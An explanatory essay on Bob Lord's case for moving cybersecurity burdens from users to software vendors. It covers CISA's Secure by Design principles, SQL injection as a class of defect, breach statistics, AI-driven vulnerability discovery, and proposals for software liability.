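# Bob Lord on shifting the burden of security from users to vendors, including AI developers

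## Bob Lord's career and the Secure by Design programme

Bob Lord is an American computer-security executive. He ran security at Yahoo and at the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and then helped to lead the Secure by Design programme at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency. Lord argues that most security failures follow from the choices of vendors, the companies that make and supply software. He says vendors have long known how to prevent many of the flaws that attackers use, but keep shipping software with those flaws because the market rewards speed, so the work of keeping people safe should move from users to vendors.

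Lord's case is partly an objection to blaming users. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *The April Fools Edition!* (2026), he writes that the phrase "human error" implies that users are the problem and "lets vendors off the hook". In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA colleague, and Lord argue instead from capacity, and want responsibility to rest "with those best positioned to prevent harm". The argument from capacity is harder to refute because it still applies when a customer really did make a mistake. A vendor that could have made the mistake harmless at low cost should have done so.

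### From Netscape to the Software Safety Institute

Lord spent the first part of his career at technology companies. Lamar Johnson of the trade outlet MeriTalk lists Netscape (which made an early web browser), AOL/Time Warner, the software company Red Hat, Twitter and Yahoo. Lord was Twitter's first security hire, and in an interview for DeleteMe's *Why Most Cybersecurity Advice Is Wrong* he recalls what public Wi-Fi was like in 2010. Websites encrypted a visitor's name and password at login but sent everything else unencrypted, including the cookie that identified the visitor. A free browser plugin, Firesheep, let anyone on the same network copy that cookie and take over the visitor's Facebook or Twitter session.

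Most companies responded by moving all their traffic to HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP. Users didn't have to learn anything, and the attack was no longer worth the trouble for nearly all potential attackers. This is a good example in support of Lord's argument, but the change was slow, and some sites still weren't using HTTPS properly a decade later. Part of the push also came from browser makers and from Let's Encrypt, an initiative that gives away the certificates that sites had complained about having to buy.

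At Yahoo, Lord uncovered two huge data breaches that had begun before he arrived, according to The Hill's *Revamping cyber at the DNC*. After the 2016 hacks, he became the DNC's first chief security officer. There he was a customer of technology vendors, with no product of his own to fix, and he had to defend scattered state party offices and campaigns. Attackers mostly got in by tricking people into giving up their passwords. His team couldn't help everyone in person, so Lord wrote a checklist that told people to install updates, use a password manager and turn on multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. He tested it on people one at a time and had to keep rewriting it. Some had never heard of MFA, and others knew it as "2FA" or "two-step verification" and didn't realize these were much the same thing, a confusion Lord blames on the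 security industry.

CISA announced in April 2022 that Lord would join as a senior technical adviser (CISA, 2022). Neither Lord nor Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, mentioned vendors' obligations to their customers in their statements. Lord spoke of making "basic cyber practices accessible to all Americans", which is roughly what he had been doing at the DNC. The Secure by Design programme, which was aimed at vendors, came a year later. Lord says in the DeleteMe interview that he started it, while CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign* counts him and Zabierek among its chief architects. Jack Cable led it with them. In his farewell message, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Secure by Design Initiative Leaders Resign*, Lord credits hundreds of people and says the work "was never a solo effort". The programme's documents are therefore evidence of what he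 helped to build, but not every sentence in them should be attributed to him.

Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Lord and Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April. By late July both had joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, where Lord became senior vice president for digital security strategy, as MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* reported. That November he launched Hacklore.org, a site that opposes outdated security advice, with an open letter signed by about a hundred experts. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025), he links the site to his earlier work by asking how to "move the burden of staying cyber safe to the technology makers", and admits he has more questions than answers.

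Lord's newest role is at the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit he and Zabierek launched on 9 November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, describes it as an extension of their work in government, where they helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products.

### What a flawed product leaves to the customer

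A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The vendor writes the patch, but customers who run the software on their own machines aren't protected until someone installs it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It includes an identifying number, a description of the flaw and the affected product, and ideally a code for the kind of mistake that caused the flaw.

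That last field matters because flaws can be grouped into classes of defect. The flaws in a class have the same kind of cause, so one systematic change can prevent them. SQL injection is the standard example. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language named SQL. If a programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, make the database run it, and perhaps read everyone else's records.

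The programmer can fix that one search box, but the login form and the order page may well have the same flaw. The systematic fix is the parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. A vendor can largely rid a product of SQL injection by making all its developers use a well-maintained library that uses these queries. The Secure by Design white paper, by CISA and its partner agencies, describes the usual alternative, in which a vendor fixes one such flaw and researchers or attackers then find another path through the code that the fix didn't cover.

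Each round of that creates work for customers. Someone at each organisation has to hear about the flaw, work out which machines run the affected version, check that the patch won't break anything, find a time to install it, and look for signs that an intruder got in first. Customers also have work to do before anyone has found a flaw, because vendors often ship a product with risky settings and a "hardening guide", a manual for making it safe, which the customer must find, understand and follow at its own expense. The agencies add that customers end up having to "research, fund, purchase, staff, deploy, and monitor" further security products to cover the weaknesses of the first. Small organisations mostly can't do all this.

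The main argument for moving this work to vendors is that a vendor can do once what thousands or millions of customers must otherwise each do separately, and often do badly. This is most convincing for flaws in the vendor's own code, which customers usually can't see. Vendors know less about settings that depend on how a particular customer's network fits together, so some of the work has to stay with the customer. Lord says in the DeleteMe interview that he wants the burden to go back to manufacturers, but that "we are where we are today", so people must keep installing updates.

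### The white paper and its three principles

CISA published the white paper *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* in April 2023. Its co-authors, listed in CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, were the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. A revision in October brought the number of partners to 17 by adding eight bodies from the Czech Republic, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Norway, Japan (two agencies) and the Organization of American States. Wheeler (2023), in *Secure by Design*, notes that the themes and structure stayed the same while the text grew from 14 pages to 36. Much of the new material responds to frequent requests to the agencies for more detail on how a company would put the principles into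 practice and prove it had done so.

The document has no legal force. According to its disclaimer, it "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document", and the agencies use the verbs "urge", "encourage" and "recommend". But with so many governments signing it, the document provided a common statement of what a responsible vendor does, which customers could cite in negotiations and legislators could borrow from. The agencies address it to "software manufacturers", their term for vendors, and extend it to companies that make AI systems.

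The first principle is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. Most companies measure their security by effort, such as money spent or patches released, and the agencies want them to measure what happens to customers afterwards. A vendor that releases a patch within a week has done well by the usual measure, but if most of its customers are still running the old version six months later, they are still exposed. According to the show's notes to Chasing Entropy Podcast's *Bob Lord on Hacklore, Secure By Design, and Why Incentives Matter*, which are a summary and not Lord's own text, shipping a patch isn't enough "if you do not know whether customers update".

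In practice, the vendor would track what share of customers run the latest version, find out what stops the rest from upgrading, and fix it. The agencies suggest upgrade tools and free licences so that hesitant customers can try the new version in a test environment first. They also suggest watching customers use the product in the field to see whether they can follow the hardening guide.

Under the second principle, radical transparency, the agencies want vendors to publish the patching figures. They also want CVE records to be correct and complete, including the root cause field, because without it nobody can tell whether a vendor is eliminating a class of defect or just repairing instances of it. The agencies acknowledge that a company that starts looking harder for flaws will find and publish more of them, so its count may rise as its products improve. Ranking vendors by number of CVE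 records would therefore penalize those that report their flaws honestly.

Under the same principle, the agencies call for legal protection for good-faith researchers, who probe products for flaws in order to report them and may otherwise risk a lawsuit. They want each vendor to publish a policy that authorises testing, promises no legal action against researchers who keep to its terms, and lets them publish their findings after a set time. Some worry that this openness gives attackers a roadmap. The agencies reply that "overwhelming evidence" shows attackers do fine without one, but they cite no source. Their claim is plausible in general but less so for flaws that have no patch yet, and the waiting period before publication is meant for those cases.

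The third principle, to lead from the top, makes executives answer for security. A vendor should publicly name a senior business executive who is responsible for the security of its products, report to its board on how those products affect customers' safety, and consider security when deciding promotions and bonuses. The agencies dislike the phrase "executive buy-in" because it implies that somebody had to persuade the executives. They reason that engineers can't make the important decisions, such as delaying a launch or rewriting an old product, on their own authority. They quote J. M. Juran, a writer on industrial quality, who knew of no company that had achieved leadership in quality without its top managers personally guiding the effort. But his observation covers only companies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others had equally committed managers and failed.

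### Secure by design and secure by default

The white paper's original subtitle paired two terms that are easy to confuse. Secure by design refers to how a vendor builds a product, including which programming language it picks, whether it uses parameterised queries and what attacks it plans for. Secure by default means the product should be safe to use as delivered, with protections switched on at no extra charge. The agencies treat the default as one part of the design, but a product can meet one standard and fail the other. A carefully written program that arrives with MFA turned off is open to anyone who steals a password, while turning MFA on does not fix an SQL injection flaw in the search box.

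Some vendors have charged extra for MFA or for a connection to single sign-on, which lets staff reach all their programs through one well-guarded login. The agencies want both included in the base product, along with security logs, which record who signed in, from where, and what they did. Without logs, a customer may never learn of a break-in, or may be unable to tell what the intruder took. For administrators' accounts, the agencies want MFA to be on unless the customer switches it off, with repeated reminders, like a seat-belt chime, until the administrator enrols. They would also replace the hardening guide with a "loosening guide", so that customers start from safe settings and read about the risk of each change that weakens them.

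Vendors have answered that few customers ask for such features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies respond that many customers don't understand what they are missing, that every feature costs something to maintain, and that hardly any vendor charges extra for keeping data intact. This argument is persuasive for MFA, because the risk of leaving it off is well established. Logs are a harder case, because storage costs rise as a customer uses the product more, and the agencies concede that a vendor may have to rebuild its logging system to make free logs affordable. Under the agencies' scheme, the cost goes into the price that every customer pays, as the cost of airbags does, and a vendor that now sells logs separately would have to give up that income voluntarily.

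## Are users, attackers or vendors to blame for breaches?

A breached company can blame an employee's mistake or the intruders' skill. Lord distrusts the first excuse. In the April Fools edition of The Hacklore Newsletter, he asks reporters to press vendors on what they are doing to fix a problem at its source before telling a billion users to change their behaviour.

The newsletter is a polemic and has no figures on how often vendors are at fault. Lord gives the evidence in *Categorically Unsafe Software*, an essay he wrote with Cable and Zabierek, two colleagues at CISA. They argue that whole classes of defect persist although the industry has known for years, sometimes decades, how to prevent them at scale. They want anyone who sees a security update to ask which class of error it fixes and why the vendor shipped the product with that error.

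### How one flawed query becomes a class of defect

SQL injection shows why they care about the class more than the individual flaw. Suppose a website checks a login by pasting what the visitor types into this command. (A real site should store only a scrambled version of the password, which the example leaves out.)

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the visitor's text starts and stops. An attacker who doesn't know Alice's password types `alice' -- ` as the name and leaves the password empty, so the site builds this:

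```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password = ''
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, and the database ignores comments, so it never checks the password. The database returns Alice's record and the site logs the attacker in as Alice.

A developer in a hurry might patch the login form to reject quotation marks. That stops this attack (and locks out anyone named O'Brien), but the same site may have a page that looks up orders by number:

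```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 1042
```

The query doesn't put quotation marks around a number, so the attacker doesn't need to type any. Entering `1042 OR 1=1` makes the condition true for every row, and the database returns every customer's order. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, repeatedly found this pattern while working on the CVE catalogue at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it. A product's early fixes often involve "a rushed patch for a single input" that leaves closely related inputs open, and attackers then find variants that get past simple filters.

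With a parameterised query, the programmer writes placeholders where the visitor's text will go:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command first and then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to compare. The attacker's input is now just a name that matches nobody, and O'Brien can log in. This protection doesn't depend on a filter that an attacker could get around. However, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort a list needs a fixed set of permitted choices. A vendor whose developers all use parameterised queries still has to look for exceptions like this one.

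Preventing repeated defects is a job for the company, and the individual programmer can't do much about it. Lord and colleagues cite a Google white paper that attributes such defects to the tools and practices a company gives its developers, and Lord and colleagues doubt that training is the best remedy. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023), by contrast, calls for "a more focused training effort". Training surely helps, but in 2007 Christey could already point to about a dozen books on secure development, and the mistakes continued. Blaming individual programmers for these mistakes is also a lot like blaming users for clicking on the wrong thing.

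### What the MITRE lists can and can't show

Christey's paper includes a test for when a flaw is the developer's fault. Other developers, including well-known vendors, must have made the same mistake before, and guidance on avoiding it must be easy to find. At least two of three further conditions must also hold: the problem is obvious to anyone who considers possible attacks, the simplest form of the attack works, or a tester could find the flaw within five minutes. He listed 13 candidate flaws, including SQL injection through a quotation mark in a login form, passwords written into the product's code, and buffer overflows triggered by typing a long string of the letter A. A buffer overflow occurs when a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for.

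In 2023, MITRE analysed the weaknesses that had appeared in all five of its latest annual top-25 lists. Lord and colleagues found that most of the 13 were still among them "in one form or another".

That qualification matters because Christey's 13 are specific blunders, while the 2023 entries are broad categories. Christey thought a flaw in one of these categories was more forgivable if an attacker needed complicated input to get past otherwise solid defences. A vendor could have removed every five-minute flaw since 2007 and still have harder ones in the same category. That does little to excuse SQL injection, because a parameterised query stops the hard attacks as well as the easy ones. It is a better excuse for buffer overflows in old products, where prevention may mean rewriting a large amount of code in another programming language.

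MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) has much the same weaknesses near the top. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, is first and SQL injection is second. Path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program was meant to share, is sixth, and the classic buffer overflow is eleventh. All four are on Christey's list. Hard-coded passwords, which MITRE (2023) ranked 18th, have dropped out of the top 25. That may be progress, but MITRE also stopped merging narrow categories into broader ones in 2025, and this change alone pushed several entries down.

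MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives other reasons for caution. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records. In a year, records of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 and records of cross-site scripting by more than 3,000, but the total number of records rose too. The share of records whose publisher named the type of flaw also rose, from 53% to 67%, so some of the increase probably reflects better labelling.

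More importantly for the question of blame, the counts aren't adjusted for how much software vendors wrote that year, and a flaw in a hobbyist's plug-in counts as much as one in an operating system. The counts also don't show whether anyone used the flaws to break in. MITRE's list does include a more useful column, the number of flaws in each class that also appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities attackers have exploited. SQL injection has 4. Operating-system command injection, ranked only ninth, has 20, the most of any class. It is the same basic mistake as SQL injection, except that the program pastes the visitor's text into a command for the operating system. But this column doesn't show whether the victims had ignored an available patch.

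### The "sophisticated attacker"

Companies often describe a break-in as a "sophisticated attack". Critics object that the phrase describes the intruder and leaves out the flaw the intruder used. Lord and colleagues make a related point when they tell readers not to focus on how attackers abuse a coding error, though neither their essay nor the Hacklore letter uses the phrase "sophisticated attack". In a 2024 keynote, Jen Easterly, Lord's former boss at CISA, asked the audience to stop glamorising criminal gangs with poetic names and suggested "Scrawny Nuisance" or "Evil Ferret" instead. She also preferred "product defects" to "software vulnerabilities", a term she thought "diffuses responsibility".

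The best defence of the phrase comes from Rapid7, the security company where Lord worked before Yahoo. Its 2015 post *Replacing Pedantry with Positive Interaction*, by an employee who admits to having mocked the phrase, responds to people who sneered that the breaches at vBulletin and TalkTalk were "just" SQL injection. The employee argues that some SQL injection attacks are trivial, but others require an attacker to combine several quirks of a system, and outsiders seldom know which kind they are seeing. Developers work under great pressure to meet deadlines, and shaming them doesn't teach them anything.

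The employee is right that outsiders are often guessing. But even a difficult attack can depend on a flaw that a standard method would have prevented, so difficulty is weak evidence of whether the vendor was at fault. The point about shame is good advice for dealing with individual developers, but it applies less to a company, which sets the deadlines.

Lord's own experience at Yahoo is a harder case. In 2014 intruders compromised more than 500 million accounts. US prosecutors later indicted two officers of the FSB, the Russian intelligence service, and two criminal hackers the officers had hired. In *Bob Lord*, a 2017 interview in The Parallax, he calls the breach "a real-life spy story" and says nobody really expects a foreign government to spend an extended period trying to hack them. He had told Yahoo's board from the start that it faced "dedicated human adversaries", and he invites critics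 to read the company's account of the breach and ask whether they would have done better.

This sounds like the excuse that he and his colleagues later attacked. He says that "the real issue with security is not a technology problem" and attributes it to people, process and culture. International Business Times' *What Companies Can Learn From The Yahoo Hack, From Its Former CiSO* went further and reported that Yahoo couldn't have prepared for the attack or prevented the damage, but that is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Lord. Lord drew a more demanding lesson. He said that security chiefs know a state may attack them but few act as if they believe it, and that a company's board and chief executive can't leave the matter to the security team.

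The interview doesn't cover how the intruders first got in, so we can't tell from it whether a better design would have stopped them. The 500 million account holders had very little to do with the breach, but the interview does show that a capable attacker and a responsible company can both be part of the explanation.

### The case for holding users and operators responsible

The strongest case against Lord starts from how break-ins happen. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches of organisations between November 2024 and October 2025. Where the first step was known, attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. They used phishing in 16% and stolen credentials, mostly passwords, in 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to talk someone into helping, often by phone. Attackers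 used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, and 62% involved a human element, such as someone making a mistake or falling for a trick.

So even by the measure most favourable to Lord, about two thirds of breaches began with something other than a vulnerability. Many victims had also left a known protection unused. In one set of cloud data in the report, 37% of organisations had an administrator's account with MFA switched off. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that 83% of incidents in which an intruder gained wider powers inside a system didn't exploit a vulnerability. The intruders often relied instead on careless settings and excessive permissions, which customers are partly responsible for managing. The Center publishes guides to safe settings, so it has some stake in this conclusion, but the argument is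 sound.

Operators also look bad on patching. In Verizon's data, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% dated from before 2024, so customers had about two years' notice.

But the same data suggest that carelessness isn't the main reason. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, compared with 11 the year before. Organisations fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, and still fell behind. Between 60% and 70% of instances remained open after a week, whatever the year or the maturity of the organisation, and Verizon wonders whether there is a limit to how fast organisations can patch. If well-run organisations face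 the same limit as the rest, reducing the number of flaws that reach customers will achieve much more than telling them to try harder.

The 62% figure is also weaker evidence against users than it seems, because it covers any breach in which a person was involved, even if a better product might have made that person's mistake harmless. Lord's example in his interview with DeleteMe is the passkey, a password replacement that works only on the real website. Someone who falls for a fake login page and does everything the attacker asks still hasn't given the attacker a way in. But when the host raised a scam in which criminals talk people out of their card details and the bank's confirmation code, Lord conceded that such things are difficult for technology to overcome, "although we hope not impossible". A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password is similarly difficult to stop with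 technology.

### What the Hacklore letter asks of users

Lord still advises users to protect themselves while they wait for vendors to improve. The Hacklore letter, *An Open Letter* (2025), which he drafted, advises the public to install updates, turn on MFA, use strong passphrases and keep them in a password manager. It also lists six pieces of advice to drop, including avoiding public Wi-Fi and changing passwords regularly.

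The advice against public USB chargers is an example of what Lord calls hacklore. In the DeleteMe interview, he recalls that someone at a hacker conference in about 2011 showed that a charging port could also be used to attack a phone. Phone makers made corrections soon afterwards, and Lord knows of no such attack on the public since. He once traced a warning to a sheriff's department, which had no cases and was only trying to be helpful. Lord thinks such warnings do harm because people will spend only a few minutes a year on their security, and a useless precaution takes up time they could have spent turning on MFA.

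The letter's signatories include security executives at Google and Microsoft, so the demands on vendors don't come only from outsiders. They write that responsibility for preventing harm "should not rest with the public or enterprises" but with manufacturers. Taken literally, that conflicts with the letter's own advice to the public and its demand that organisations plan to stop relying on passwords. Lord still asks people to act because they have to live with the products they already have. This resolves most of the conflict, since a user can be the person best able to reduce a risk now, for example by installing a patch, without being to blame for it.

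This settles less about whether organisations are to blame. The letter says that if an employee's mistake does great harm, the organisation's system was brittle by design, which makes the organisation partly responsible too. It is hard to see a large company as merely a victim of its vendor if it leaves MFA off for its administrators despite years of warnings. Lord himself says in *Hacklore, the Valentine's Day Edition* (The Hacklore Newsletter, 2026) that if a website is open to interception, the site's operator should fix it.

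### What AI vulnerability discovery changes

All of Verizon's breach data predate the jump in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026), more than 99% had no patch at the time. Anthropic gave only a small group of large technology companies access to the model so that they could strengthen their products first.

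Patches have since arrived in record numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* that Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in July, 620 in August and 972 in September, 112 of them critical. He sees this as AI helping defenders more than attackers. But AI systems can also study a patch and work out how to attack the flaw it fixes, so he thinks customers now have to install updates immediately. That is far faster than Verizon's median of 43 days.

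The change gives vendors less excuse for not knowing about flaws in their products. Christey's test already allowed for standards to change over time. He noted that one type of flaw well known in 2007 would have been forgivable in 2001, when it was still rare. If a vendor can now run a model over its own code and find in an afternoon what used to take an expert weeks, many more flaws start to look like ones it should have caught before release. This applies less to a volunteer project that can't afford the model or people to check its findings.

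The effect on customers depends on how they receive the fixes. A user with automatic updates may get hundreds of fixes in one monthly download and hardly notice. When a vendor runs the software on its own servers, it can install the patch for everyone. Patching is hardest for organisations that must test each update against their other systems, and for factories and power grids that can't easily stop their machines. One security executive told Goldman that they can no longer realistically fix everything in time, and that software needs built-in protections that make flaws hard to exploit. His company works in this field, but Verizon's figures on patching are consistent with his view.

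Finding flaws faster also doesn't prevent new ones. A vendor could use AI to repair SQL injection flaws quickly, one at a time, and never make its developers use parameterised queries. Schneier expects the monthly counts to keep rising and then fall as the models run out of vulnerabilities to find, but the counts won't fall if vendors keep adding vulnerabilities of the same kind. Microsoft has promised to publish the root cause of each vulnerability in its CVE records, so outsiders should be able to check whether it keeps repeating the same kinds of flaw.

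## How to make vendors bear the cost of insecure software

A vendor can know how to prevent SQL injection and still decide that it isn't worth the money. Lord thinks such incentives, more than a lack of technical knowledge, keep known defects in products. In an interview summarised in *Why secure-by-design is an incentives problem, with Bob Lord* (Lewis, 2026), he declined to offer another technical framework, since plenty exist, and instead asked why companies keep shipping defects they know how to prevent.

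Justin Sherman, who interviewed experts at Google, Microsoft and several other organisations with Eugenia Lostri, describes the same pressure in *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice* (Pell, Lostri and colleagues, 2024). Sherman says every company faces economic pressure to release products as quickly as possible, and that the schedule usually doesn't account for security.

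### The vendor's calculation

Suppose preventing a defect costs the vendor P, the expected harm from leaving it in is L, and the vendor would bear a share s of that harm. A vendor guided by cost alone prevents the defect only if

P < sL

Prevention is worthwhile for everyone taken together whenever P is less than L. The trouble comes when P falls between sL and L.

In an invented example, a company sells billing software to clinics, and moving all its database queries to a safe library would cost $2 million. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance of a mass break-in that does $100 million of damage, so the expected loss L is $10 million. The licence disclaims all liability, but the vendor would still have to write an emergency patch and would lose some customers. If that comes to 10% of the damage, sL is $1 million. Leaving the flaw in therefore saves the vendor $1 million on average, but makes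 the vendor and its customers together $8 million worse off.

Suppose a new law voids the disclaimer and the vendor expects to pay 40% of the damage. Then sL is $4 million, and prevention is cheaper. Any share above 20% would be enough, so liability can work even if many victims never sue. But if the safer version also delays the launch and costs $3 million in sales, P rises to $5 million and the vendor's share has to exceed 50%.

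Lord and colleagues also argue that preventing whole classes of defect is probably cheaper for the vendor in the long run, because emergency fixes keep pulling developers off other work. This is in tension with the incentive argument. If it is true of a particular defect, P is already below sL, and the vendor is making a mistake that better accounting could correct without a new law. Zabierek, by contrast, says in Data Security Decoded's *Secure by Design, Secure by Default, Secure by Demand* (2025) that vendors are behaving rationally in a misaligned market. Both may be right about different defects, but s needs to rise only for the defects that fit Zabierek's explanation.

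Licence disclaimers are one reason s is low. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, explains the US law in Pell and Dempsey (2024), *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*. A merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that nothing is seriously wrong with them, but can usually cancel that promise with words such as "as is". The promise may not apply to software at all, because vendors mostly license it instead of selling it, and courts disagree about whether it is a good or a service. Courts are also reluctant to make a company compensate strangers for purely financial losses, as Musser (2025) notes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, and most losses from software failures are of that kind.

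In 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, to steal data on more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* later reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and intended to collect the full $15 million of its cyber-insurance. Victims had brought a class action for negligence and breach of contract, so vendors can be sued over insecure software, but such lawsuits are hard to win.

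### Is software in its "pre-seatbelt era"?

In DeleteMe's podcast episode *The Ralph Naders of Cybercrime?* (2026), Lord and Zabierek compare software with the cars of the 1960s. Nader, the campaigner who wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed*, claimed that the Chevrolet Corvair was prone to roll over in tight turns. Owners could order a part from a magazine and bolt it to the underside, according to Huard's DeleteMe article *Secure by Design* (2026). Customers who have to add MFA and patches to software they have bought are in a similar position.

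According to the show notes for the Chasing Entropy Podcast, Lord thinks software is still in its "pre-seatbelt era". Car makers once competed on looks and lifestyle, and customers didn't know to ask for safety. That changed only when norms, regulation and accountability changed.

The comparison with cars works for incentives, since buyers can't inspect a program's code any more than they can a car's suspension. The Corvair is a weaker example, because a 1972 federal study found that its early models were no more likely to roll over than comparable cars. A product's notoriety doesn't prove much without crash statistics, and for software, MITRE's counts of CVE records are a poor substitute.

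Software also changes after sale. This helps Lord's case because a vendor can often send out a repair overnight, while a car maker has to recall a faulty model, so the vendor has less excuse for leaving a flaw in place. But it also hurts his case, because an inspector who approves a program in January may know little about the version people are running in March. Updates can also cause failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of machines and grounded flights.

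The biggest difference between car safety and software security is that attackers adapt. Seat belts work as well as they did fifty years ago because the physics of a crash hasn't changed, while a filter that stops today's attacks may be useless next month. A fixed list of required safety features therefore suits software less well than cars. But parameterised queries will still work next year because they don't rely on filtering out attacks. The comparison with seat belts is most convincing for classes of defect that have a fix like this.

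### Remedies short of liability

There are several ways to change the vendor's calculation, and Lord hasn't endorsed them all equally clearly.

| Remedy | What it adds to the vendor's costs | Evidence of Lord's support |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Lost sales if the product is unsafe | Essay he co-signed |
| Disclosure | Embarrassment over repeated defects | Essay he co-signed |
| Voluntary pledge | Damage to its reputation if it breaks a promise | Essay he co-signed |
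| Regulation | Fines or loss of market access, even if nobody has been harmed | Host's summary of his views on car safety |
| Liability | Payments to victims after harm occurs | Listed by Huard, without a quotation from him |

Huard's list of needed changes includes mandatory standards, independent audits and an end to liability protections for known vulnerabilities. The list may well be close to Lord's views, but it is Huard's summary.

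Customer demand is the least coercive remedy and probably the weakest by itself. Zabierek says vendors report no demand for more security, while customers say they want it but don't know how to ask for it. She calls software a "credence good" in Data Security Decoded, meaning a product whose quality is hard to judge even after use, like a car repair. CISA's Secure by Demand guide gives customers questions to ask vendors, such as how they are eliminating SQL injection and whether security logs are free. A bank can refuse to buy until it gets good answers, but a dentist's office has much less bargaining power and may not be able to tell whether an answer is good.

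Disclosure would help with that, because outsiders could do the checking. It is also the main purpose of several goals in the Secure by Design Pledge, which CISA launched in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to work for a year on seven goals:

- increase the use of MFA
- reduce default passwords
- reduce whole classes of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy that lets researchers test products and report flaws
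- publish complete and timely CVE records, including root causes
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in

The pledge started with 68 companies and had more than 300 by the time Lord and Zabierek left CISA in 2025. That is impressive growth for something with no legal force, but signing doesn't show that a company improved its security. Most of the goals call for measurable progress but set no minimum, so a company could meet them with a small improvement. When the podcast's host asked Zabierek for an example of a successful implementation, she talked about the programme's principles and didn't name a company. Good figures from signatories would be hard to interpret, because companies that were already improving had the most reason to sign. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

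### Dempsey's standard for liability

Perfect software is impossible or unaffordable, so making vendors liable requires a way for courts to decide how secure software must be. Dempsey's proposal, as Schneier describes it in *On Software Liabilities*, divides flaws into three buckets: easy to find, hard to find, and everything in between.

For the easy cases, Dempsey wants a list of features that should never appear in a product, such as default passwords, path traversal and buffer overflows. A vendor that shipped one would be almost automatically liable for the resulting harm. He would have CISA consult the public and then draw up the list from MITRE's catalogue, which had 934 types of weakness when he spoke.

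No list can cover everything, so for flaws in between he borrows the design-defect test from product liability law, which courts already apply to cars and toasters. A court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product safer without costing much more.

A safe harbour would protect vendors from liability for hard-to-find flaws if they had followed sound development practices. These might include fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see if it breaks, and automated code analysis. For any flaw, people could sue only if someone had exploited it and caused actual damage. Dempsey added this limit to keep people from hunting for harmless flaws and demanding money.

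The details of the safe harbour matter a great deal. Dempsey complains that the best-known US framework for secure development lets developers define their own risks, so a company that underestimates them can comply while doing very little. Robert Thau, a reader of Schneier's blog, objects to the list of easy flaws because understanding a type of defect doesn't mean that anyone can detect every instance of it. His objection is fair for path traversal but less so for SQL injection, where a vendor can forbid the unsafe way of building queries. Vendors will also find it harder to claim the safe harbour as AI tools make hard-to-find flaws easy to find.

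### Objections to liability

Dempsey's middle category still leaves courts to work out the standard of care case by case, which he admits is slow and expensive. Juries usually don't give reasons, so other vendors may not learn from a verdict what to do differently. In R Street's *Software liability*, the policy expert Pugh worries that people will exploit an ambiguous law for money and that good companies will suffer along with bad ones. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that users are badly placed to secure software but would rather make vendors' development processes more transparent than let people sue. Dempsey answers that a company can follow a process faithfully and still ship an insecure product.

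Musser's objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the standard is clear. Every customer runs the same code, so a single mistake can harm all of them at once, and the total damage can exceed the vendor's annual revenue within hours. Bankrupting one of a handful of security companies might leave the public less safe.

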